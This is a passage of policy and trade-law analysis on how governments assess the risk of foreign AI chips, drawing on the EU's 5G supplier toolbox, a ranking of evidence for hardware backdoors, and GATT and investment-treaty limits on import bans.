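The EU's rules grew out of concern about Chinese equipment in 5G mobile networks. In January 2020 EU governments agreed on a "toolbox" of measures, including assessing each supplier's risk and keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of a network. The toolbox is not binding, and member states have applied it unevenly. In June 2023 the European Commission said that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would extend the approach to other critical sectors and make some of the restrictions mandatory.

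The 5G measures do not restrict AI chips, but they show how a government might. Their criteria for judging a supplier include the quality of its products and its ability to keep delivering them. They also cover its ownership, its links with a foreign government, and whether its home country's laws let officials put pressure on it without democratic or legal checks.

The EU's approach fits the guidance better than the reported Chinese directive, because the EU published its criteria and they could in principle apply to a supplier from anywhere. Critics can object that the EU chose criteria that Chinese companies were bound to fail. The EU could best answer this by applying them to American companies too. American surveillance law can also compel some companies to cooperate in secret, and a law on chip tracking would give the Commerce Department new powers over products already in Europe.

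### What counts as evidence of risk

The experts did not set a standard of proof in 2021. Hidden functions in hardware are hard to find, and the guidance lets a government act before it has found a working backdoor. But it should have more evidence for a broad or lasting ban than for a request for information. From strongest to weakest, the evidence might be:

1. an independent laboratory's finding that the product contains a harmful hidden function
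2. a known technical weakness or remote-control feature, together with a foreign law that lets officials exploit it
3. a foreign law that could compel the supplier to cooperate, with no sign of a weakness in the product
4. public proposals to add tracking or an off-switch to future products
5. the supplier's nationality.

When China summoned Nvidia in July 2025, its public case rested mainly on proposals, with some evidence that tracking was technically possible. That justified questioning Nvidia but did not show that the H20 was unsafe. If Congress passes the tracking requirement, China will be able to cite an American law instead of a bill. The law would be better evidence that the United States wants to know where its chips are, but not that they contain a secret off-switch. A fully disclosed location check would not be a hidden function.

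An importing state's ban on foreign chips also has to comply with trade law, however strong the evidence of risk. Article III of the GATT forbids states to treat imports worse than domestic products in rules on their sale, purchase or use. It exempts goods that a government buys for its own purposes and not for commercial resale. Chips for a ministry's own data centre may well qualify, but chips for a subsidised company that rents computing power to the public are a harder case.

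If that exception did not apply, China would probably turn to the GATT's security exception. It would need the same broad reading of "emergency" or "military establishment" that the United States needs for its export controls. The United States could not easily object, because it maintains that WTO panels cannot review a government's security claims.

Investment treaties, as well as trade law, may constrain bans on foreign chips. After Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks, the company started an arbitration in 2022 under an investment treaty between Sweden and China. A foreign chipmaker with investments in the importing country might be able to do the same without persuading its own government to bring a case.
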